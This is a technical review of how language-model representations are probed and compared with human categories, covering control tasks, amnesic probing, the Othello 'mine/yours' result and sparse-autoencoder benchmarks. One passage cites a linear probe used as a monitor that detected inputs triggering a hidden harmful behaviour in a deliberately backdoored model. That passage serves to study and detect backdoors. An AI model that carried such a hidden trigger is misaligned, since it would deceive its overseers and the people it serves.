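Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang. They split a probe's average loss into three parts:

$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q).$$

Here $p$ is the true relationship between representations and tags, and $q$ is the probe's estimate of it. The loss can be low because the representation is informative about the tags, which $I(T;R)$ measures, or because the probe fits $p$ well. These are separate terms in the loss, and Zhu and Rudzicz equate them with Hewitt and Liang's two explanations of a high score. But a probe that fits $p$ well is what Pimentel and colleagues want, and it is different from a probe that has memorised a list of words.

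Zhu and Rudzicz also show that the dispute makes little practical difference. Hewitt and Liang randomise the labels, while Pimentel and colleagues degrade the representation. If both comparisons use loss, their errors differ only by terms that are irrelevant to choosing a probe. The proof assumes that the random labels are independent of the representation, but in Hewitt and Liang's control they are not, because the word determines the label and the representation identifies the word.

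The experiments provide little evidence that the equivalence holds for real controls as well as ideal ones. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and Pimentel and colleagues' criterion was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 is perfect agreement. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high because it is similar to the correlation between accuracy-based and loss-based versions of a single criterion. But those correlations were also low, between 0.06 and 0.18, so it seems more natural to conclude that none of these criteria agree much.

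Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested the independence assumption more directly, though that was not their original purpose. They wanted to do without a separate probe. Instead, they trained a short series of vectors to go in front of the text, so that the language model GPT-2 would produce the tag itself. They compared this with ordinary probes, both on GPT-2 and on a copy whose weights they had reset to random values:

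| Method | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Randomised copy, real tags | Randomised copy, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

By selectivity on GPT-2, prompting is the worst method, at 19.8 points, and the linear probe is the best, at 40.8. Results on the randomised copy suggest the opposite. Prompting did barely better there than always naming the most common tag (12.58%), so it seems able to learn very little by itself.

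If control accuracy measured only the probe's ability to memorise, it should have been about the same on the trained and scrambled networks. With prompting, it fell from 74.48% to 7.66%. That comparison is a little unfair, because the trained vectors work through GPT-2's layers, and scrambling those layers may disable the method. But the ordinary probes also lost 24 and 13 points. A trained model evidently makes words easier to recognise, which helps any probe memorise their tags. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation, and comparing it across models or layers mixes their effects.

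### Controls on recent models

The survey by Barez and colleagues still lists control-task baselines first among its standards for probing research, despite these objections. Designing a control task is largely a matter of deciding what a probe might memorise. Hewitt and Liang's version requires units that recur with a fixed label, as words do. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* used it for parts of speech in six languages and found positive selectivity at every layer in all of them except Igbo, although raw accuracy was generally high. The method has no obvious extension to multi-word names or the topic of a whole article, so for those the researchers compared their models with untrained networks.

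*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes use a hidden state from the model's written reasoning to predict whether copying that state into another run will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a given position the same random label. Another shuffles the real outcomes among the states at each position, so that position no longer helps to distinguish them. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The shuffled version is a better control than random word tags would have been, because it targets the shortcut these probes could have taken.

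A control can also be too easy to beat. For a model that answers questions about images, *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigned each question a random answer from A to D and retrained the probe on those answers. Selectivity was above 25 points at the position where the model produces its answer, and below 10 at an earlier position that was supposed to carry visual reasoning. But learning the random answer to one question doesn't help the probe predict the random answer to another. So if the test questions are new to the probe, the control can only score about 25%, and subtracting that score does little more than correct for guessing.

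In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), by contrast, the control changed the conclusion. The correct colour of an object was among a probe's top ten guesses at least 82% of the time in all six language models tested. But a control probe did as well or better in every model, presumably because ten guesses cover most of the common colours. Without the control, the researchers would have reported six false positives. For other tasks the margin was large. For example, a probe for a word's general category beat its control by 74 points in one model. Yet in most of the models, adding a direction to the internal state made the model perform the colour task. A direction can therefore affect what a model does even when no probe the researchers tried could read the task from its state.

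### Information that a model has but does not need

The reverse is more common, where a probe succeeds in predicting a label that the model does not use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) created such cases deliberately by training small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the decision. They trained comparison networks on the same number of pairs of mixed tense, then probed both groups for tense with a separate set of sentences, ensuring that the probe could not succeed by memorising particular verbs.

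Probes for tense scored between 78% and 83% on the networks whose task didn't require tense, and between 80% and 83% on those whose task did. Guessing would have scored 50%. Probes for whether the subject or the object was singular or plural gave similar results, between 72% and 82%. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks were built on. With random word vectors, the scores for tense fell to between 61% and 64%, but they were still about the same whether or not the task required tense.

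In an artificial, non-linguistic task, Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to tell whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and inserted a *c* at a random place in half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe was less accurate on networks with smaller internal states, which suggests that a network with spare capacity retains information it doesn't need.

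A probe used as a monitor only has to detect a difference, whether or not the model relies on the direction the probe reads. Barez and colleagues, for example, describe a linear probe that almost perfectly identified the inputs that triggered a hidden harmful behaviour in a model trained to have one. But whether the model relies on that direction matters a great deal to someone who wants to know which categories the model uses.

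### Deleting what the probe reads

To test whether BERT uses a property, Elazar and colleagues deleted it from the representation, a method they call *amnesic probing*. Each step subtracts the representation's component along the direction $w$, of length one, that a linear probe reads:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w .$$

They repeated the step with new probes, because a new probe can usually find the same property along another direction. By this test, BERT relied on part of speech but hardly at all on where phrases begin, although probes could predict both.

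Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much damage deleting the property did. With only six data points, a real but moderate relationship could easily have gone unnoticed, so the individual cases are more convincing than the correlation. The damage also has to be compared with that from random deletions. Removing the labels of dependency links reduced BERT's accuracy at naming visible words from 94.1% to 7.1%, but this required deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random ones reduced accuracy almost as far, to 12.3%.

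Deleting one property may also delete others that go along with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its final step. For coarse parts of speech, accuracy on hidden words rose from 33.3% to 66.5%. They take such recoveries as evidence that the deletion was specific. However, BERT had scored only 57.0% before the deletion. The correct tag of a hidden word is a strong hint about the word, so the labels gave BERT more information than it had lost and could also have made up for the loss of other information.

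Many studies delete only the one direction that a probe has found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this is not enough to remove the information. Suppose a representation stores the same value twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can still read $y$ from the second. The model's performance collapses if it uses the first copy and doesn't change if it uses the second, but the information remains in both cases.

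Jiang found both patterns in networks that had learned artificial tasks. In a small network that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, deleting the probe's direction reduced accuracy by almost a third, although a new probe could still read the depth without error. In a pretrained model fine-tuned to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%. Deleting more directions until no linear probe worked destroyed almost all of that model's performance, which suggests that it did use the information. In two pretrained models, this repeated deletion reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, compared with less than 3% for random deletions of the same size. The largest model had only about 410 million parameters, and even repeated deletion would miss information stored in a non-linear form.

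Both studies also found that a property can be easiest to read at one layer and matter most at another, so the layer where a probe scores highest may be the wrong place to look for a category. In Jiang's pretrained models, probes did best several layers after the layer where deletion did the most damage. For hidden words in BERT, part of speech was easiest to extract near the end of the network, but removing it was especially harmful around the third of the twelve layers and at the last.

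### The alternatives that controls leave out

If a probe predicts linguists' categories better than random tags, those categories fit the representation better than an arbitrary list does. But another sensible set of categories would also beat random tags, so high selectivity gives no reason to prefer one annotation scheme to another. Similarly, comparing the model with an untrained network tests what training contributed, but not whether training produced the labeled category.

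Deletion gets closer to the model's own workings, but it starts from the same labels. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from BERT, for example, its accuracy on hidden determiners fell from 82% to 17%, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In the sentences they inspected, BERT now predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" where it had predicted "and", "of" and "a". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number for which it predicted a noun or a verb rose from 200 to 3,982. Much of the damage therefore looks like the loss of a single distinction, between grammatical words and content words. Deleting all twelve part-of-speech tags also removes this distinction, even though none of the tags represents it.

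If a model had a category that matched "noun" for 97% of words, a linear probe for nouns would score about 97%. Random tags would be much harder to learn, the code for the real tags would be short, and deleting the direction the probe found would harm the model's predictions. A model whose category was exactly "noun" would give the same results, apart from a few points of accuracy that most researchers would attribute to noise. The two models differ only on the words where the first model's category and the human label disagree, and the evaluation counts those words as the probe's mistakes.

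## How do a model's own categories differ from the labels?

Probes learn from labelled examples, so they detect categories that people have already defined. In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) withheld most of the label information. One of their tasks used *named entities*, phrases such as "Pierre Vinken" that annotators had labelled by type: person, organisation, date, percentage and so on. The probe was not given the types and learned only to distinguish entities from other noun phrases, but its design encouraged it to sort the entities into its own types.

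### Subclasses that nobody labelled

An ordinary probe for a yes-or-no question computes one score and converts it to a probability with the logistic function, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Michael and colleagues' method, *latent subclass learning*, computes $N$ scores, one for each of $N$ unnamed subclasses (32 in their experiments), and combines them:

$$P(\text{entity} \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{W_i x}\Big) = \frac{\sum_i e^{W_i x}}{1 + \sum_i e^{W_i x}} .$$

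Here $x$ is a vector that the probe's first layers compute from the model's representations, and $W_i$ holds the learned weights for subclass $i$. The sum is large if any one score is large, so a phrase counts as an entity if it fits at least one subclass. The probe assigns the phrase to the subclass with the highest score.

This formula allows the probe to put every entity in one subclass, so Michael and colleagues added two penalties, one for using the subclasses unevenly over a batch of examples and one for splitting probability between subclasses on a single example.

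The subclasses have no names, so the researchers replaced the usual F1 score with a version computed example by example. For each example, precision is the share of its subclass that has the same gold label, and recall is the share of examples with its gold label that fall in the same subclass. Both are averaged over all examples. On a large version of BERT, a probe trained on the entity types had an F1 of 0.87, while latent subclass learning reached 0.48. Putting every example in one subclass would score 0.23.

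The 0.87 is evidence that information about the types is present in BERT's representations, while the 0.48 is closer to evidence about how those representations are organised. It suggests that the types only partly match the divisions that stand out there. The 0.48 may be slightly too high, because Michael and colleagues used agreement with the gold labels to decide how strong the two penalties should be.

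Some of the models' subclasses closely matched human types. ELMo's matched "person" with an F1 of 0.81, and BERT's matched "date" with 0.70. But BERT scored only 0.48 on persons, whom it tended to group with places and nationalities, and ELMo scored only 0.38 on dates. Both models scored 0.03 or less on events, laws and languages. The annotation distinguishes cardinals ("three") from ordinals ("third"), but both models grouped small cardinals, up to about seven, with the ordinals and separated them from larger cardinals.

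For semantic roles, the probe found more categories than the annotators had. Michael and colleagues measured this with the effective number of classes, which is the number of equally common classes that would give the same entropy. It was 8.7 for the PropBank labels, 18.7 for BERT's subclasses and 22.4 for ELMo's. BERT's subclasses had a precision of 0.52 for "Arg0" but a recall of only 0.17, so the probe had split the role into smaller categories. This split is plausible because "Arg0" covers both the buyer in a purchase and the dancer in a dance.

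However, the penalty for uneven subclasses also encourages the probe to split classes. On a task about which phrases refer to the same thing, the annotation has only one class, but the probe found about 15. It doesn't always do this. On another task, where the annotation has an effective 25 types of relation between entities, it found fewer than four. The extra semantic roles are therefore probably real distinctions in the representations, but their exact number means little.

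Michael and colleagues describe their test as having high specificity and low power. If a category appears without being labelled, that is strong evidence that it, or something like it, is prominent in the representation, but the model may also have categories that do not appear. The near-zero score for laws is therefore weak evidence that BERT has no category of laws.

### Four kinds of mismatch

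These results include examples of four ways in which a model's categories can differ from human ones.

- The model *splits* a human category if it divides the members among several categories of its own, as BERT seems to do with "Arg0".
- It *merges* two human categories if one of its own covers both, as with people and places in BERT.
- It *cuts across* human categories if one of its own takes part of one and some or all of another, as with small cardinals and ordinals.
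- It *lacks* a human category if none of its distinctions corresponds to it. Laws are a possible case.

Suppose each of the model's categories has its own unit, and a researcher scores the units against human labels. If the model splits a labelled category into several, each unit will have high precision and low recall, and if it merges several labelled categories into one, the reverse is true. A category that cuts across the labels can score badly on both. If the model lacks a labelled category, no unit will score well on that label, but this also happens if the method has failed to find the right unit.

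The number words are an example of how misleading the scores can be. Suppose a test has 30 small cardinals, 30 large cardinals and 40 ordinals. A unit that is active on exactly the small cardinals and the ordinals detects the model's category perfectly.

| Detector | F1 against "cardinal" | F1 against "ordinal" |
|---|---|---|
| The unit | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| A unit that is always active | 0.75 | 0.57 |

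Against "cardinal", the unit has 30 true positives, 40 false positives and 30 false negatives. Its F1 is 0.46, far below that of a unit that is active on everything and so distinguishes nothing. Against "ordinal", it has 40 true positives, 30 false positives and no false negatives, for an F1 of 0.73. A researcher who named each unit after its best-matching label would call this one a rather unreliable detector of ordinals. She would count "three" and "five" as mistakes, although they belong to the unit's own category as much as "third" does.

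Finer labels would not fix this by themselves. If the annotators had marked small and large cardinals separately, the unit would score 0.60 against "small cardinal", and "ordinal" would still be its best match. Only the combination "small cardinal or ordinal" would give it a perfect score. The researcher could search through combinations, but 20 labels allow more than a million, enough that some would fit a meaningless unit fairly well by chance.

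### Black or white, mine or yours

The best-documented case of researchers testing for the wrong category comes from the board game Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It learned to predict the next move from only the list of squares already played, without the rules or the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

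To test whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes at each layer to tell whether a given square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% error on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network, so their extra capacity alone could not explain the improvement. Li and colleagues concluded that the model did represent the board, but not in a simple linear form.

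Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained model but changed the labels. Their probes classified each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest error at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (Li and colleagues) | black, white, empty | 20.4% |
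| One hidden layer (Li and colleagues) | black, white, empty | 1.7% |
| Linear (Nanda and colleagues) | black, white, empty | 25.0% |
| One hidden layer (Nanda and colleagues) | black, white, empty | 1.3% |
| Linear (Nanda and colleagues) | mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

With the new labels, the simplest probe made fewer errors than the more powerful one had made with the old labels. The model might use the new categories because the game's rules are the same for both players, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the mover, whatever their colour. A model that represents discs as "mine" and "yours" can use one procedure for every turn.

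A little arithmetic shows why the linear probes failed on colour. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc that is "mine" and $-1$ for one that is "yours", and let $t$ be $+1$ on Black's turns and $-1$ on White's. The disc's colour, with $+1$ for black, is then

$$c = m \times t .$$

A probe with a hidden layer can multiply $m$ and $t$, but a linear probe can only add them. Always answering "empty" would be right about 53% of the time. Identifying every empty square and guessing the colour of the others at random would be right about 76% of the time, which is roughly the linear probes' accuracy. The linear probes had apparently learned which squares were occupied but very little about colour.

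This bears on the dispute about whether probes should be simple. The more powerful probe correctly detected that the information was present, with nearly perfect accuracy. But it probably computed the colour from two things that the model represents separately, which hid the mismatch between the labels and the model's own categories. The linear probe's poor score was the clue that something was wrong with the question, although at the time it was natural to conclude that the model's representation was complicated.

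Causal evidence also failed to expose the problem at first. Li and colleagues altered the model's internal state until their probe classified one disc as a different colour, and the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Nanda and colleagues made the same kind of change by just adding the direction for "mine" or "yours". Over 1,000 test positions, the model's predicted moves then contained an average of 0.10 errors when checked against the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 0.12 using Li and colleagues' method and 2.72 with no intervention. Both methods work because, in any single position, changing a disc's colour also changes its owner. The better evidence for "mine" and "yours" is that a fixed direction works regardless of whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the model that attend only to every other move, as expected if the model keeps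 the two players' moves separate.

The result has held up in later work. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" succeed even on a single-layer version of the model, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) starts from the linear representation. Researchers have since used board games to test sparse autoencoders.

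"Mine" cuts across "black" in the sense defined above, because it covers black discs on Black's turns and white discs on White's. A unit that detected "mine" perfectly would have a precision and recall of only about one half against "black". Yet "mine" is an ordinary human category, and Li and colleagues could have worked out the correct labels from the disc colours and the number of moves played. Nanda and colleagues remark that choosing "mine" looks sensible in hindsight, and they warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

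They doubt, however, that there is always one correct description. Suppose a model of the physical world computes gravity, and one of its neurons stores the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron could be a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. If we choose the category that a linear probe can read, the answer is squared distance. But that standard assumes that models store their categories as directions, so it can't be used to test that assumption.

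Even the better labels do not describe everything Othello-GPT does. In the second half of a game, the model often finds the legal moves before the layer where the probes can read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also has simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are empty.

### Clustering first and labelling afterwards

There are only a few sensible ways to describe a disc in Othello, but language has too many categories to try one at a time. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, therefore started from the model's representations. They grouped the last-layer representations of about 210,000 word occurrences in news articles into 1,000 clusters by similarity, then asked annotators what the words in a cluster had in common. The annotators examined 279 clusters and found 243 (87%) meaningful. They described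 these with 174 different labels, such as places in Germany or ice-hockey teams, and most were much narrower than the labels in any standard scheme.

Dalvi and colleagues then compared all 1,000 clusters with existing schemes, counting a match if at least 90% of a cluster's words had the same tag. Part-of-speech tags matched the most clusters, but still only 30% of them. When the researchers merged these tags into nine coarser ones, 50% of the clusters matched.

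This criterion measures precision and ignores recall, so it penalises merging categories but not splitting them. For example, BERT's decimal numbers fell into two clusters, one of percentages and one of sums of money. Both count as matches for the tag "cardinal number", although each leaves out many cardinal numbers. Dalvi and colleagues say that treating numbers as one category may be misleading when BERT handles them so differently. The 30% figure therefore overstates how closely BERT follows the part-of-speech scheme. The figure also excludes grammatical words such as "the" and "of", which the researchers removed from the data.

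The clusters that matched no human-defined category fell into three types. Some combined existing categories, such as different forms of verbs. Others had a clear theme that none of the schemes covered, such as compound words. The rest made no sense to the annotators. One of the clusters that did make sense grouped "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". An evaluation based on grammatical labels would have missed this association, which matters to anyone worried about bias.

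The clusters depend partly on the researchers' choices, though, and not only on BERT. Dalvi and colleagues chose to use 1,000 clusters after two standard methods for choosing the number gave unreliable results. With fewer clusters, percentages and sums of money would have been grouped together, because they were neighbours in the hierarchy that the researchers divided into clusters.

*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to seven models. It used much the same human categories, which included shared sequences of letters and dictionary meanings as well as grammar. The share of clusters that matched at least one category ranged from 43.6% for XLNet to 72.4% for the multilingual XLM-R. XLNet did better than BERT on a standard set of language tasks even though fewer of its clusters matched, so these shares don't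 rank the models by quality. The multilingual models scored highly largely because they break words into smaller pieces, which produces many clusters of words that share a few letters.

A count of matches also needs a baseline. In *Latent Topology Induction for Understanding Contextualized Representations*, Fu and Lapata (2022) sorted BERT's last-layer representations into 2,000 groups by a different method, in which each group has a learned position in the space of representations. Of these, 931 matched at least one of five sets of annotations. When Fu and Lapata gave the groups random positions instead, 841 still matched. They attribute this to the flexibility of the network that their method uses to rebuild sentences from the groups. It is probably also because BERT gives similar words similar vectors, so even an arbitrary division of the space will tend to keep them together. With a baseline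 this high, the 931 matches are much weaker evidence about the learned groups than they first appear to be.

Three annotators looked at a sample of about 144 of the other 1,069 groups and could interpret roughly 85% of the sample, most often as words with related meanings. A low match rate can therefore reflect gaps in the annotations as well as faults in the method. The remaining 15% might be failures of the grouping or concepts that people lack.

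### Finding where the disagreement lies

A single agreement score doesn't show which categories cause the disagreement. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) examine how a model's uncertainty is spread over a hierarchy of human categories. For example, if an image classifier gives probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% to three species of tree, it is uncertain about the species but assigns a total probability of 100% to "tree". If it had given the same probabilities to an elephant, a mushroom and a chair, moving to broader categories would not have resolved the uncertainty.

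To measure this, Boggust and colleagues add up the probabilities of the narrow categories within each broader one. They then compute how much the entropy, $H$, falls from the lower level to the higher one, on average over a set $D$ of examples:

$$\text{abstraction match} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} \big( H_i^{\text{lower}} - H_i^{\text{higher}} \big) .$$

Entropy falls from 1.37 bits to zero in the example with the trees but stays at 1.37 bits in the other example. Researchers can calculate the measure separately for each part of the hierarchy, and a companion measure lists the pairs of categories that the model most often confuses.

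Boggust and colleagues tried this on a classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes that its makers arranged in 20 groups of five. For images of babies, boys, girls, men and women, moving from the single classes up to the group "people" removed 74% of the classifier's uncertainty. But the classifier had settled on a single class or group in only 18% of its mistakes. Most mistakes involved confusion between groups that are unrelated in the hierarchy.

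For one image, the classifier's prediction was split between shark, whale and dolphin. This counts as serious confusion under the hierarchy, because sharks are fish and the other two are mammals. In a 32-by-32-pixel image, however, all three are grey shapes in water, so grouping them is reasonable. The hierarchy also has two separate groups of vehicles, mainly because every group had to have exactly five members. The measure detects the disagreement, but a person has to decide whether to change the model or the hierarchy. Medical coders and officials used the same approach to compare hospital records with the International Classification of Diseases. Some of the discrepancies they found were known faults in the classification, and the World Health Organization had recently addressed a few of them.

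Abstraction alignment uses only a model's outputs and assumes that a model confuses things it represents as similar. It also needs an existing hierarchy, so it can show that two categories are oddly close but not that a category is missing. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) try to detect missing categories from a model's internal state.

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distances from the North and South Poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other. When the traveller dives into the ocean, both distances shrink, which makes no sense without the concept of depth. They call a missing concept of this kind *frustrating*, because it relates to two known concepts in a way that conflicts with how those two relate to each other.

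To look for such conflicts, they train a concept bottleneck model on the known concepts, which gives each one a direction $q$ in the space of representations. They also train a sparse autoencoder on the same representations, and each of its latents has a direction $d$. The similarity between known concept $r$ and latent $j$ is

$$S_{rj} = \frac{q_r^\top F d_j}{\sqrt{q_r^\top F q_r}\,\sqrt{d_j^\top F d_j}} ,$$

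where the matrix $F$ gives more weight to directions that affect a separate classifier's answer on the task, especially for examples it is unsure about. Without $F$, this would be the ordinary cosine of the angle between the two directions. With $Z_{rl}$ for the similarity between two known concepts, calculated in the same way, latent $j$ frustrates the pair if

$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{rl}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_{rj} S_{lj}) .$$

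For the traveller, the two distances oppose each other, so $Z_{rl}$ is negative. Depth opposes both distances, so the product of its similarities to them is positive. A pair's frustration score is the largest value of $|S_{rj} S_{lj}|$ among the latents that frustrate it, or zero if there are none.

A high score is better understood as a sign that the two known concepts don't account for something that matters to the task. Parisini and colleagues call this pattern a "contradiction", but that word is too strong, because three arrows in a plane can all oppose one another if each is at 120 degrees to the other two.

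In 50 simulations of the round and the flat Earth, the score was significantly higher for the round one, while a version without $F$ did not distinguish them. Parisini and colleagues then used real data. One task was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which oppose each other, and the missing concept was sentiment intensity, which rises with both. Another task was telling gulls from terns in the CUB photographs. The known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the missing concept was a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, the score for the known pair fell when the researchers added the missing concept to the bottleneck model.

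The evidence is thin. Both comparisons had a p-value of 0.0488, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and each used ten training runs that shared most of their data. The method also depends on the disputed assumption that a sparse autoencoder's latents are a guide to the model's own concepts. Above all, the researchers chose each missing concept in advance because it had the right pattern of correlations. A harder test would start with a high score and use it to find a concept that nobody had listed.

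## How are sparse autoencoders scored against concepts people expect?

Checking a network's units against labelled concepts predates SAEs. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) did this for the individual units of image classifiers.

### Matching units to parts of a picture

Bau and colleagues merged several image collections into one, with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts of objects, whole objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark individual pixels. For each unit, they found the positions where its activation was in its highest 0.5%, and treated these as the region the unit detects. They then compared this region with the region that people had labelled:

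$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|} .$$

$M_k$ is the region where unit $k$ is active, $L_c$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, and the sums run over the images. If a unit is active on 100 pixels, a concept covers 200, and 50 pixels belong to both, the score is 50/250, or 0.2. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its score for some concept exceeded 0.04, and named it after its highest-scoring concept. A layer's score was the number of concepts with at least one detector.

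A threshold of 0.04 is very lenient, equivalent to an F1 of about 0.08. It has to be fairly low, because a unit that is active on 0.5% of positions can't cover much of a common concept. The best possible score for such a unit on a colour that fills 10% of all pixels is about 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

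They also asked people whether the names fitted, using units that people had already managed to interpret. In the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of names written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, because the collection had too few labels for simple colours and textures. A unit that detects something the collection doesn't label can't score well, even if a person looking at the images can see the concept clearly.

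One experiment gives good reason to take the matches seriously. Bau and colleagues replaced a layer's 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that preserves all the information, so a linear probe would do equally well before and after. But the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If the human categories were unrelated to how the network divides its computation among units, the rotation should have made little difference.

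### Is there a latent for each concept?

SAEs are supposed to find better units than the network's own, so researchers test them in much the same way. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on properties such as sentiment and the language of a text. For each task they trained a tiny probe on every latent separately, and recorded the loss of the best one:

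$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[\, y \log \sigma(w z_i + b) + (1-y)\log(1 - \sigma(w z_i + b)) \,\big] .$$

Here $y$ is the gold label (1 or 0), $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ before the SAE sets the weaker latents to zero, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The probe learns only two numbers, a weight $w$ and an offset $b$, so it can do little more than choose a threshold. The loss is low only if a single latent already separates the two classes.

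On GPT-2 small, SAEs with more latents generally had a lower probe loss, and SAEs did substantially better than single entries of the model's representation. For SAEs trained on GPT-4, the loss also fell during training, even though training used no labels. This suggests that learning to reconstruct representations tends to produce latents for at least some concepts that people expect. The improvement with size is harder to interpret, because with more latents to choose from, the best one will match a label better by chance. Gao and colleagues add that the test "leans on strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural".

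*k-sparse probing* allows a concept to have more than one latent. It is one of eight tests in a widely used suite by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*. Their version has 35 tasks from five datasets: people's professions, the product and sentiment of Amazon reviews, the language of parliamentary proceedings, programming languages, and news topics. For each task the researcher:

1. averages every latent's activation over the words of each text;
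2. selects the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between texts with the label and texts without it;
3. trains a linear probe on those $k$ latents alone and tests it on new texts.

Karvonen and colleagues mainly report results for $k=1$, because a single latent is easiest for a person to interpret. The scores fell within a narrow range, so the test barely distinguished between SAE designs, though all the SAEs scored higher than single entries of the representation.

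A later version uses 113 datasets, taken from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). It also adjusts the probe's settings more carefully, by testing them on held-out parts of the training data. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran both versions on the same SAE, which had about 65,000 latents:

| Version | Accuracy, one latent | Accuracy, five latents |
|---|---|---|
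| Original, 5 datasets | 72.2% | 85.2% |
| Later, 113 datasets | 76.3% | 80.0% |

In the original version, five latents did 13 points better than one. So for many of these concepts, either the SAE has split a single feature of the model across several latents, or the model has no single feature for the concept. The score is the same in both cases. It also covers at most 35 of the SAE's 65,000 latents, one for each of the 35 tasks.

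A less demanding approach checks only whether a unit's activations differ between concepts. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how far apart each unit's activation distributions were for different concepts. Across five datasets, the concepts were better separated in SAEs than in the neurons of the two underlying language models. This measure gives credit to a latent that is weakly active on one concept and strongly active on another, which a test for on-or-off detectors would penalize.

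### Tasks and games with known variables

For a few tasks, researchers know which variables the model has to track, and they can use those variables as the right answers. Karvonen and colleagues describe a test that Makelov, Lange and Nanda published in 2024. It used a task that earlier researchers had traced through GPT-2 small. The model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. The relevant variables are the two names and their order.

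Makelov and colleagues used this knowledge to build a *supervised dictionary*, a set of directions that represent the values of the known variables, and compared SAEs with it. The supervised dictionary shows how well any set of directions can do on the same representations, so if it also fails, the SAE is probably not the cause. But someone has to work out how the model performs each task before building the dictionary, which makes the method hard to apply widely.

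Board games need less preparation. In another 2024 study, a group led by Karvonen tested SAEs on models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves. A program can compute the position of every piece from the moves, so the labels need no annotators and contain no errors. However, accurate labels can still be for the wrong concepts, as researchers found when they probed an Othello model for "black" instead of "mine". The results are also weak evidence of how an SAE would do on ordinary text, for which nobody can compute a complete list of what the model should represent.

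### Does changing a latent change only one thing?

A latent can match a label without affecting the model's output. Four of the tests in *SAEBench* therefore change or delete latents and measure the effect. One suppresses latents that are active on texts about biology, then checks whether the model gets worse at questions about dangerous biology but not at questions on other subjects.

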